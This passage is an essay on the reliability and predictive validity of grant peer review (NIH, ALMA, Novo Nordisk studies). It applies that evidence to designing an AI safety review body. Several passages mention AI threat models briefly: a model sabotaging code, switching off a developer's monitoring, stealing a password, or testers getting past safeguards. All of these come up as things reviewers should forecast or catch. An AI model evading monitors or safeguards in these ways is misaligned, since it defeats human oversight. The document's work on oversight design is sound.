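A low ICC matters most if it changes what the funder or regulator does. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied how far Australian medical grants depended on the choice of panel. They took the scores that panels of seven to thirteen members had given 2,705 applications in 2009, and repeatedly drew new sets at random from each application's scores, as if a slightly different panel had met. Of the 620 applications that had received funding, 59% lost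 it in some of these redraws. Of all the applications, 9% always won funding, 29% sometimes did and 61% never did.

The 59% figure includes applications that failed in only a few of the draws, so it is not the share of awards that another panel would have reversed. The method may also understate disagreement, because it reused scores from people who had sat through the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more. They cite a more direct test in which new reviewers assessed 75 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had funded and 75 that it had rejected. The decision changed for 25% of the proposals, compared with about 50% if the new decisions had been made by coin toss.

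Bigger panels made the Australian decisions more stable. Graves and colleagues estimated that with panels of eleven, each additional reliable decision would cost about 18,500 Australian dollars, or 3% of the average grant.

Bartoš and Martinková use reliability to estimate the proportion of wrong choices. The NIH funded about 18% of applications and had roughly three reviewers for each. With an ICC of 0.34, they estimate that about 40% of the funded applications were not among the best 18%, and that about 9% of the rejected applications were among the best 18%. The true error rates are probably higher, because the calculation assumes that reviewers are measuring the right thing and differ only by chance.

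Astronomers disagree about as much as medical researchers. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analyzed more than 160,000 reviews of proposals to use ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. Since 2021, most teams that apply have had to supply a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals. Two reviewers who ranked the same two proposals put them in the same order only 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Expert panels had agreed no more often before they met, though discussion raised their agreement to between 63% and 71%. About a quarter of the proposals were one reviewer's first choice and another's last.

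Even with agreement this low, ten reviewers can produce a fairly stable ranking, as long as their errors are independent. If scores follow a bell curve, 56% to 57% agreement about order corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers, close to the ICC of 0.20 in the worked example. ALMA averages ten reviews per proposal, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives that average a reliability of 0.71.

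Agreement also depends on whether reviewers must give an exact score or only a yes or no. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of invented applications. For a summary with no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers gave the same overall score, compared with 29% for one with weaknesses in both the method and the investigator. Yet *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether a poor application was good enough to fund, compared with 33% to 35% for the top applications. So reviewers may agree that an application is too weak to fund even when they would give it different scores.

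The high agreement about poor applications is encouraging for a regulator, who mainly needs to know whether a system is over the limit. But some of that agreement came from the choice of threshold, because the range of failing scores was about three times as wide as the range of passing ones. Reviewers would probably agree much less about a system close to the limit.

### Noise or useful difference

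Some disagreement between reviewers may be valuable. A biosecurity specialist who scores a safety file much lower than everyone else may have found a gap that the others lack the training to see. Sandström and Thelwall argue in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) that reviewers often differ systematically because they give different weight to originality, feasibility and an applicant's record. Hesselberg and colleagues add that very high agreement could mean the reviewers are too alike to catch each other's oversights. An organizer who chose reviewers only to raise the ICC could end up with a worse panel.

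However, much of the disagreement between reviewers is too short-lived to come from differences in expertise, which shouldn't change within weeks. Schmaling and Gallo had 83 of their reviewers score the same summaries again two weeks later. Averaged over six criteria, the ICC between the first and second scores was between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the summary. Everyone in each comparison scored the same summary, so the ICC measures the share of the variation between reviewers that was stable, and about half to two-thirds was not. Some of the instability may come from the method, because reviewers chose from numbers and words the first time but only from words the second. Most of the groups were also small, with 26 to 30 people.

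A review body could test whether disagreement reflects useful differences in expertise by including at least two reviewers from each specialty. If it does, two biosecurity specialists should agree with each other more than either agrees with a specialist in monitoring. If they disagree with each other just as much, the disagreement is probably noise. The Norwegian experts' greater disagreement is weak evidence of noise, since the funders may have picked experts on different parts of the same application.

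Even useful disagreement is a problem for a small panel. If only one available reviewer understands a particular risk, the verdict depends on whether that person is on the panel. More reviewers would help whether the disagreement is useful or not, but the right way to treat a single very low score depends on whether it comes from noise or expertise. The organizer should average it with the others if it's noise, but if it comes from expertise, the organizer should find out the reason first, because four reviewers who missed a serious gap shouldn't outvote the one who found it.

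### A procedure for an AI review body

A body that reviews AI systems could measure its own reviewers' agreement as follows:

1. Gather about twenty safety files that differ widely in how dangerous the systems seem. If recent files all describe similar systems, avoid range restriction by adding older ones, or altered copies with serious problems inserted. A body with fewer files can have reviewers score each risk in a file separately, but six scores from one file provide less information than scores from six different files.
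2. Write down the exact question and describe what each score means, with examples of the evidence that would justify it. Reviewers can then score a practice file and compare their reasons, as Schmaling and Gallo suggest. This may not help much, since Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials that found no clear evidence of an effective way to train reviewers.
3. Give at least six reviewers the same version of every file, with the same redactions, and collect their scores before they talk to one another. If nobody has time to read all the files, each reviewer should still score several, and each file should have several reviewers. Forscher and colleagues used this arrangement to separate differences between proposals from differences in reviewers' leniency.
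4. Ask reviewers to score a few of the files again some weeks later, to measure occasion noise.
5. Calculate the ICC for a single reviewer and for the average of the panel. For judgments of danger, use the version for absolute agreement. Report the typical gap in points as well.
6. Give a margin of error, which will be large. For the 72 applications with three reviewers each that Erosheva and colleagues analyzed, the ICC was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.52. With twenty files and six reviewers, an estimate of 0.30 would have an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.
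7. Work out how often the panel would make the wrong decision about a system near the limit. Erosheva and colleagues propose a statistic of this kind for grants. Suppose the limit is 5, a system's true danger is 6, and the reviewers are as noisy as the divided panel in the invented example. A panel of three would wrongly clear the system about 25% of the time, and a panel of twelve about 9% of the time.
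8. Publish the results, including the number of reviewers, how they were chosen and the range of the files. Developers have little reason to object, because an ICC calculated across twenty files doesn't reveal anything confidential about any of them.

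## Testing whether scores predict what happens

A funder can measure how much reviewers agree as soon as the reviews arrive, but it has to wait years to learn whether they were right. The largest test so far followed 137,215 research grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 (Li and Agha, 2015, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*).

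Each application had a percentile score, which was its rank among the applications the same committee reviewed that year. The best score was 0 and the worst was 100. For every grant, Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers. They looked only at applications that had won funding, so the money couldn't explain why some did better than others.

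Grants with better scores had better results. But reviewers could produce this pattern without any insight into the research, by favoring well-known scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore adjusted for more and more facts about the grant and the applicant. The table shows how much results differed when a score was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

| Adjusted for | Papers | Citations |
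|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| The above and the applicant's earlier papers and citations | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| All the above and degrees, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

Most of the gap in citations remained after the adjustments, so reviewers had probably learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' résumés. They were best at spotting potential breakthroughs. After all adjustments, a score 10 points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents. The scores didn't help identify which grants would lead to little-cited papers. That is discouraging for a regulator, who needs reviewers to spot failures above all, although the NIH had already rejected the worst proposals before this test began.

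### Why a second team found so little

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, because the NIH's funding cutoff is now seldom above 20. Among these, each extra point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, but the score explained less than 1% of the variation. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

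The two results are compatible because Li and Agha measured how much the average result changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score predicts the result of a single grant. Scores in the narrower band had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. At 9.6 citations per point, a difference of that size corresponds to 54 citations, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 600 citations among individual grants. But 9.6 citations is about 3% of what an average grant received, so the drop per point is steeper than the 2% that Li and Agha found before any adjustment.

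The narrower range of scores explains part of the difference. Fang and colleagues dropped grants that scored worse than 20, which reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 10.2 points to 5.6. If the slope stays the same, this alone cuts the share of variation that the scores explain by about 70%. Fang and colleagues also suggested that Li and Agha's result was partly due to grants with poor scores, which would not win funding today. A post on the blog Nintil calls this implausible, because the relationship in Li and Agha's charts still holds without those grants. Three-quarters of Li and Agha's grants scored 20 or better, and the relationship was steepest among the best scores.

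The rest comes from how the two teams handled citation counts, which are extremely skewed. The median grant received 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few grants received thousands. Li and Agha used a model based on proportions, so the gap between 80 and 100 citations counts the same as the gap between 4,000 and 5,000. When a straight line is fitted to the raw counts, the second gap counts as fifty times larger, so a few highly cited grants dominate the result. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects this choice explains the dispute, and prefers proportions for data this skewed.

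Fang and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which skewed citation counts can't distort. The AUC is the probability that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half, with ties counting as one half. Perfect prediction would give 1, and tossing a coin would give 0.5. The NIH's scores gave 0.54.

This is almost exactly what Li and Agha's result implies. If the logarithms of citation counts follow a bell curve, and the counts have the median and average that Li and Agha reported, a 2% drop in citations per point produces an AUC of about 0.54 within the narrower band. So the scores contain a little information about each grant, which helps a funder awarding thousands of grants but is nearly useless for choosing between two.

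Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications, and that the NIH choose among those by lottery or according to its priorities. Going by their own figures, a lottery would probably select grants that are cited less. If the NIH could fund half of the top 20%, choosing the better-scored half instead of drawing lots would improve the average score by about 5 points, which corresponds to about 48 more citations per grant, or 16%. The gain is nearer 8% using Li and Agha's adjusted figures. Applicants who narrowly miss out are right to blame bad luck, but a funder that spends billions should probably still choose by score, unless the extra reviewing costs more than the gain is worth.

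Much of the gain may come from a few outstanding applications. Fang and colleagues found that only grants scoring 2 or better received clearly more citations than those below them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may recognize the best 2%, or that famous applicants may attract both high scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments make it unlikely that fame explains the whole pattern, but they can't capture everything that makes a scientist well known.

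### What other studies add

Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, studied 6,873 new grants for research on the heart and blood vessels. They counted a paper as a success if it received more citations than 90% of similar papers from the same year. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these papers, but the AUC was only 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The better-scored grants had received more money, and the link with scores disappeared when the researchers counted successes per million dollars.

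Dividing results by cost makes sense for a funder that wants the most from a fixed budget. But it is a harsher test of the reviewers, who were not asked to predict results per dollar.

*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018), a rapid assessment of 105 papers, concludes that peer review is "at best only a weak predictor of future performance". Six of the comparisons it cites between review scores and later publications and citations found no association, and two found a weak one. Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies and reached a more favorable conclusion. They report some evidence of validity in 71% of the studies that looked only at funded work and in 91% of those that also tracked unfunded applicants, though many of the effects were small.

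Counting studies this way is biased against weak effects, because a small study will usually miss them. The correlation in the band Fang and colleagues studied was about 0.09, and a study needs about a thousand grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. One of the earlier studies they cite as finding no relationship had just over 400 grants.

Grant reviewers' scores appear to predict results, but only weakly among proposals that are already good. It is much harder to say how well they predict results across all proposals.

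### The missing outcomes

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that nobody has yet run a proper test. Both worked at the NIH center that manages most of the agency's peer review, so they had an interest in the answer, but their objections are good.

One study examined 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. Nobody knows what the unfunded ones would have produced. Of the funded applications, 97% had scored 30 or better, so any test on them covers a severely restricted range of scores.

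A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *r* is the correlation over all proposals, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals divided by the standard deviation among all of them, then:

Observed correlation = (u × r) / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose the true correlation between scores and results is 0.40, and the funded proposals have 40% of the full spread of scores, which is roughly what remains if scores follow a bell curve and a funder takes the best tenth. Across all proposals, the scores explain 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in results, and other things explain 84%. Among the funded proposals, the scores' contribution shrinks from 0.16 to 0.16 × 0.40², or 0.0256, while the 0.84 stays the same. The scores now explain 0.0256 / 0.8656, or 3%, of the variation. The correlation among funded proposals is the square root of that, 0.17, so fairly useful reviewers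 appear almost useless.

Lindner and Nakamura give a real example from pilot training. Robert Thorndike's selection test had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best test scores. The formula predicts about 0.34 for that group, so range restriction probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Perhaps nearly all of the best applicants passed, which would have left little variation in results for the test to predict.

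A funder can also run the formula backward to estimate the correlation over all proposals, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the ones it rejected. For example, the correlation in Fang and colleagues' band is 0.09. If reviewers' underlying scores follow a bell curve and the band holds the best 20%, the correlation over all applications is about 0.19. If the straight line through the percentile scores continues to 100, it is about 0.41. The first assumption is no more than plausible, and the second can't be right, because at a loss of 9.6 citations per point the average grant would have none by about the 40th percentile.

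The few low-scoring applications that get funded are also a poor guide to those that don't. About 15% of the grants Lindner and Nakamura examined had won funding ahead of applications with better scores, because NIH staff saw promise in them. Staff also negotiate with applicants to fix problems the reviewers raised. Budgets and timetables changed most for the projects with the worst scores, so the project that produced the results often differed somewhat from the one the reviewers had scored. Li and Agha's data show a trace of this, with worse scores going with more citations among the 1% of funded grants that scored worse than 50.

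Both problems make reviewers look worse than they are, and both also occur in AI. For example, a developer may fix a flaw because a reviewer warned about it. If no accident follows, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Academic journals offer a way around the missing outcomes, because authors usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. But Clancy notes that in a much smaller sample from three medical journals, the journals had rejected the 14 papers that later received the most citations. Journal reviewers also have an easier job, since they can read the finished research.

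### The 2009 stimulus

In 2009, the NIH used about $1.7 billion from the federal stimulus package to fund grant proposals that it had reviewed favorably but rejected because it couldn't afford them. Researchers could then compare these with the proposals that the NIH had funded normally.

*Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared 2,790 stimulus projects with 9,866 normal ones across the NIH. Nintil quotes results showing that the normal projects produced 17.9% more papers per dollar and 12.5% more impact per dollar. Clancy reports that about 7% of normal projects produced a paper in the top 5% for citations, compared with 4% of stimulus projects. In their 2014 manuscript, Park and colleagues found that the two groups were equally likely to produce no papers.

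*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) seems to contradict this. It compared 165 stimulus grants with 458 normal ones at one NIH institute, which funds heart, lung and blood research. The normal grants produced more papers each (8.5 compared with 6.0), but they were also larger and longer, with a median of $1.87 million over 4.9 years compared with $1.03 million over 3.0 years. Citation impact per million dollars, adjusted for subject and year, was almost the same, at 2.03 for normal grants and 2.15 for stimulus grants.

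A likely explanation for the disagreement is that Danthi and colleagues' sample was too small. The middle half of their stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68 on the same measure, so the study had little chance of detecting a gap of 12.5%. They also compared medians, which can miss a difference in the number of very successful projects, the kind of difference Park and colleagues found. Dividing by cost doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies did that. Park and colleagues' larger study is better evidence that the NIH's first choices were better on average.

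The study by Park and colleagues is weaker evidence about the reviewers. They had no review scores, so they compared all the normal projects, including the best, with all the stimulus projects. Comparing only projects just above and just below the cutoff would probably have shown a smaller gap. NIH staff also chose which rejected proposals to fund with the stimulus money, and they had to spend it quickly. Those proposals had all received good reviews, so funding them extended the range of scores among funded projects only a little.

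Park and colleagues found that the gap almost vanished when they adjusted for features such as team size, past funding and the institution's record. They thought the NIH might have little insight beyond such easily observed facts. But they measured team size by counting the people named on the papers that each project later published. Successful projects publish more papers and therefore tend to name more people, so this adjustment removes part of the difference under study. Li and Agha adjusted only for facts available at the time of the review, and most of the citation gap they found remained.

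### Whether citations measure promise

All of these tests assume that citations show how good a project is, which Lindner and Nakamura reject. They argue that authors often cite a paper because it supports their case, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies that find little. Many of the striking results turn out to be exaggerated or wrong. A reviewer who marks down a proposal for weak methods may therefore be right even if the resulting paper is widely cited.

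Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles from the *American Sociological Review* that found no significant relationship between review scores and later citations. The reviewers had mostly discussed whether the arguments were sound, and none had mentioned how often others might cite the article.

Noise in citation counts makes reviewers look worse at judging research than they are, but shared biases can make them look better. If both reviewers and later authors favor prestigious universities, scores will predict citations even when neither has much to do with the quality of the research. Clancy also points out that other studies find stronger relationships using the same noisy measure, so noise can't fully explain the weak results.

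A funder could use several measures instead, but only a quarter of the studies Gallo and Glisson reviewed did so. They tried a very simple measure themselves, checking whether each of 227 funded medical projects had published anything. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) had earlier found that reviewers' scores for these projects correlated moderately with citations. A third of the projects had published nothing. Their median score was 1.9, compared with 1.7 for the rest, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), so the scores hardly predicted which projects would publish nothing.

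Citations would be an especially odd test for AI designs, because a proposed safety method could collect hundreds of them from people explaining why it doesn't work. A better test would be whether the design did what its developers said it would, and whether anyone then used it. There is little reason to expect reviewers to find these outcomes easy to predict. Guthrie and colleagues mention a study of early-stage technologies in small businesses, in which reviewers' opinions only weakly predicted commercial success.

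### Keeping a record that can be scored

An AI review body can avoid many of these problems by deciding what counts as success before it begins. Lindner and Nakamura's conditions for a proper test are a good guide. The test should cover the full range of cases, the projects shouldn't change after the review, and the measure should reflect what the reviewers were supposed to judge.

The reviewers should write down predictions that someone else can later mark right or wrong. "The model poses a serious cybersecurity risk" is too vague to check. A better prediction is "There is a 30% chance that a separate team with 100 hours of access to version 2.1 will switch off the developer's monitoring at least once by March 31, 2027," which specifies the version, the event, the deadline and the team that will run the test. The reviewers should also record the date and which documents they had seen. If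 the prediction is confidential, they can leave a sealed copy with a third party so that nobody can change it afterward.

Catastrophes are too rare to test predictions against, so reviewers should mostly predict smaller events that will happen to some systems and not others. These could include the results of tests nobody has run yet, safety incidents the developer has to report by law, or flaws users find within three months of release. A reviewer who can't predict small failures deserves less trust, though predicting them well doesn't prove that the reviewer can foresee large ones.

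The test needs to include the systems that the body advised against. In the invented record below, reviewers predict whether a testing team will get past each system's safeguards within 30 days. The penalty, called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

| System | Advice | Stated probability | Did testers get past? | Penalty |
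|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| B | Release | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| C | Withhold | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| D | Withhold | 90% | No | 0.81 |

If the body counts only the systems it cleared, its average penalty is 0.025, which looks excellent. The average over all four systems is 0.225, hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%.

The developer would have to let a team test C and D on its premises even though it never released them. A body could choose at random which systems get thorough testing, whatever the reviewers thought of the documents, but nobody should release dangerous systems at random to collect data. The team should test the version the reviewers read about, before the developer fixes anything, and should not know what the reviewers predicted.

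Funders can do the equivalent by backing a few rejected designs at random. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that funders consider using a lottery in part of the process, partly because it would let them evaluate their decisions. According to Fang and colleagues, New Zealand's Health Research Council already used one for its Explorer Grants. A funder wouldn't learn much about the proposals it usually rejects from a lottery among the best ones, so a few awards should go to designs with poor scores. If that is too expensive, the funder can at least follow rejected designs that are funded elsewhere.

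Covering the full range of systems also makes the record useful much sooner. If reviewers' scores have a true correlation of 0.40 with the outcomes, a review body needs about 50 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the body tracks only a narrow band of similar systems, in which the correlation falls to 0.17, it needs about 260. Few review bodies will see that many systems in a decade. They can make several predictions about each system, but these provide less evidence than the same number spread over different systems, because misunderstanding one system could make all the predictions about it wrong.

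## Choosing the reviewers

The people best able to understand an AI system usually work on similar ones, so friendships, money or favorite theories may bias them. People from other fields are more likely to be impartial but may miss a serious flaw. Studies of how research grants are reviewed have measured how much closeness to the subject helps reviewers and how much it biases them.

### Whose scores predict results

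A domain expert is a reviewer whose own work is close to the subject under review. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, tested whether domain experts predict results better. Their data were 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research, from 2012 to 2018. The 72 reviewers sat on the foundation's committees and scored proposals independently before they met.

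The researchers measured expertise by using a language model to turn each proposal's title and summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They did the same with the titles and abstracts of each reviewer's publications, then calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. One endocrinologist scored 0.93 for a proposal on treating obese patients with prediabetes, 0.78 for one on bowel cancer and 0.41 for one on brain disorders. The closest quarter of matches, those scoring about 0.83 or more, counted as expert, so the endocrinologist was an expert on the first proposal but not the other two.

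The table shows how many citations the funded projects typically had by the end of 2023, grouped by the score a reviewer gave beforehand. The number of scores is in brackets. (The figures are converted from averages of logarithms, so a few famous papers don't dominate them.)

| Reviewer's score | Domain experts | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 28 (413) | 42 (823) |
| Second fifth | 14 (195) | 50 (639) |
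| Third fifth | 17 (60) | 55 (132) |
| Fourth fifth | 6 (8) | 34 (97) |
| Worst fifth | 3 (6) | 52 (122) |

Projects that experts scored worse mostly did worse. The other reviewers' scores show no clear pattern.

These figures leave out the proposals that the foundation rejected. To correct for this, Franzoni and colleagues first estimated each proposal's chance of funding from its score and other facts. A proposal funded despite a poor score probably had some strength that the score didn't capture, so they then allowed for this hidden strength when relating scores to results. The method needs something that affects funding but not the research itself, and they used the reviewer's workload that month. This choice is debatable, because reviewers are busiest when a call for proposals is popular, and popular calls may attract different applicants. But the researchers found the same pattern without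 the correction.

After the correction, each step down in an expert's score was associated with about 46% fewer citations and 18% fewer papers. (The paper's figures of 63% and 20% are differences in logarithms reported as percentages.) For other reviewers, the drop in citations was about 8%, which could easily be chance.

Reviewers from neighboring fields are evidently of some use too. Franzoni and colleagues divided reviewers into four groups by how close their expertise was to the work, and scores predicted citations in every group except the most distant. A one-step drop in score went with 26% fewer citations in the second most distant group, 20% fewer in the second closest and 51% fewer in the closest.

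Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores. By analogy, a famous machine learning professor who has never worked on monitoring may be a poor judge of whether a developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

### When experts are wrong

Franzoni and colleagues also measured each reviewer's error by comparing the fifth in which the reviewer placed a proposal with the fifth in which its results fell. Experts made larger errors on average, at 1.9 fifths for citations compared with 1.6 for other reviewers. The researchers conclude that experts are accurate when they judge a proposal negatively but often overrate the ones they favor.

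The evidence for the first half is thin. Only 14 expert scores in the two worst fifths were for funded projects, so we know little about how the proposals experts disliked turned out.

The second half is partly a product of the method. Reviewers scored proposals relative to all applications, but the researchers could rank results only among funded projects. Of the experts' scores for funded projects, 61% were in the best fifth, but only a fifth of funded projects could finish in the best fifth for results. The same problem affects other reviewers' top scores, but experts' top scores were further off, by 2.2 fifths compared with 2.0. Chance would give 2.0, so the experts' favorites did slightly worse than the typical funded project.

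The reviewers who predict best can also overrate projects the most, because someone who scores every project too high can still rank them correctly. Experts gave more favorable scores on average than other reviewers did, although the projects they scored went on to receive fewer citations. They may overestimate the importance of their own field, favor proposals that fit what they already believe, or deliberately promote their field. The foundation had already excluded anyone with a declared conflict of interest, so its rules did not remove this bias.

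Another weakness of the study is that the foundation chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received more mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. The researchers compared each reviewer's scores for proposals close to and distant from their expertise, but this only partly solves the problem. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a better test, in which at least 490 scientists would each predict the results of a project chosen at random from either their close matches or their distant ones. The test was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*.

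Expertise may have a smaller effect. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that expertise in a field did not make people's forecasts of social science experiments more accurate. Perhaps this is because any trained researcher can understand a short description of such an experiment. A safety file is long and technical, so expertise probably matters more for judging one.

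### Better informed and more biased

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. Li counted an application as in a reviewer's area if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research.

In a draft covering almost 100,000 applications, Li (2013) separates reviewers' expertise from their bias. A well-informed reviewer sees quality more clearly, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, while a biased reviewer helps or hurts both alike. To distinguish these effects, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications too. Li measured quality using papers that applicants published within a year of the review and that closely matched their proposals. Rejected applicants also publish such papers, and work published so soon is unlikely to depend on the new grant.

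Li also had to separate the effect of having close reviewers from the effect of being well known, so the study compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. In an early version of the study, each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3%, according to Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*.

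Overall, the benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, excluding the close reviewers would lower the quality of funded projects by about 3%, so a rule meant to make decisions fairer would also make them slightly worse.

### Why closeness sometimes lowers scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, seem to have found the opposite. At an American medical school, they randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of 150 short proposals about hormone-related disease. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it nearly a point lower than the most distant ones.

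Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own work. The researchers think this is because experts notice more flaws. If experts had been marking down rivals, scores should have dropped sharply for the closest proposals. The study didn't measure the proposals' true quality, so it can't show whether the harsher scores were more accurate.

The two results can both be right, for several reasons:

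- **Names.** NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and could favor people they respected. The medical school's reviewers could not.
- **The measure of closeness.** Li looked for reviewers who had cited the applicant, which often implies some approval. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of proposals and publications, and a reviewer can share a subject with someone whose work they have never thought worth citing.
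- **The stakes.** NIH committees help decide which fields get major funding. The first round at the medical school awarded prizes of $2,500.
- **Harshness and insight.** A reviewer can give low scores to everything and still be the best at telling good proposals from bad ones. Boudreau and colleagues measured mainly the first, and Li measured both.

A safety file resembles an NIH application more than an anonymous proposal, because everyone knows who built the system and a lot of money may depend on the verdict. Friends of the developer are therefore likely to be too lenient, and its competitors may be too harsh.

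The studies also disagree about what experts judge best. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts were most accurate when their judgments were negative, but report that Li's close reviewers were better at recognizing strong applications and no better at recognizing weak ones. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that experts will reliably spot a dangerous system.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored much lower. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores followed the same pattern whether reviewers worked close to the proposal's field or far from it, so a funder can't fix the problem by choosing reviewers from a different field. The most novel proposals may also have been worse, which is hard to rule out because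 nobody can randomly assign novelty to otherwise identical proposals.

### Conflicts of interest in AI

Few people understand the most advanced AI systems without having worked for a company that builds them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Others have consulted for a developer, own its shares or hope to work there. Those who hope to work for a developer are the hardest to identify, because a young researcher who wants a job at Anthropic has no financial tie to declare.

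Existing rules deal with these ties in different ways:

| Body | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Reviewers declare conflicts before they start, and those with a conflict take no part in the decision |
| EU notified bodies | Must be independent of the maker and its competitors; assessors may not help design or sell high-risk AI or do consultancy that threatens their independence |
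| Scientific panel advising the EU's AI Office | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests |
| US federal officials | May not work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job |
| METR | Takes no payment, only free use of models |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation reminds reviewers that they represent the foundation, not their employer. The EU's rules for notified bodies are the strictest as written, but the manufacturer usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

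Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the most competent reviewers. Even the NIH, with thousands of reviewers to choose from, would lose some quality by excluding those close to the applicants. An AI review body might have only a few dozen candidates who understand how to monitor a model for sabotage, so it could lose much more. To address this problem, American law allows an outside expert on a federal advisory committee to get a written waiver of the financial conflict-of-interest rule if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

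But the grant studies support only part of this case. They found that knowledge of the subject made reviewers better, but not that financial ties to the applicant did. The two often go together in AI, but an organizer can choose reviewers who have the knowledge without the ties. A former Google engineer may know as much about monitoring as a former Anthropic engineer, and has less reason to be lenient toward Anthropic.

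A sensible rule would bar anyone who works for the developer or a direct competitor, owns shares in either, helped build the system or is discussing a job with the developer. Reviewers could also agree not to join the developer for a year afterward, though the review body might have to pay them more. Reviewers should publicly disclose older ties, but these need not disqualify them. The organizer should ask former employees whether they have signed anything that limits criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity.

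People the rule excludes can still help. A former member of the developer's monitoring team could answer the panel's questions on the record without scoring anything.

### A panel of five

Suppose a developer wants a new model to write and run code inside the company with little human supervision. The safety file argues that monitoring would catch any attempt at sabotage. An organizer could choose these five reviewers:

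| Member | Ties | There to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring researcher | Left another developer three years ago and sold the shares | Attacks the monitor would miss, and tests too easy to reveal them |
| Second monitoring researcher | University employee who has criticized the developer's method | Weak assumptions that people who use the method take for granted |
| Statistician | None | Conclusions from too few trials, and failed tests left out of the results |
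| Security engineer at a bank | None | Ways for the model to steal a password or switch off the monitor |
| Aviation accident investigator | None | Hazards the file never mentions, and safeguards that could all fail together |

The reviewers include two monitoring researchers because domain experts predict best. Such experts may overrate work in their own area, so the two should come from different schools of thought, which makes them less likely to overrate the same things. They may well disagree, and the organizer shouldn't replace one of them for that reason. In Norway, subject experts disagreed slightly more than other reviewers did.

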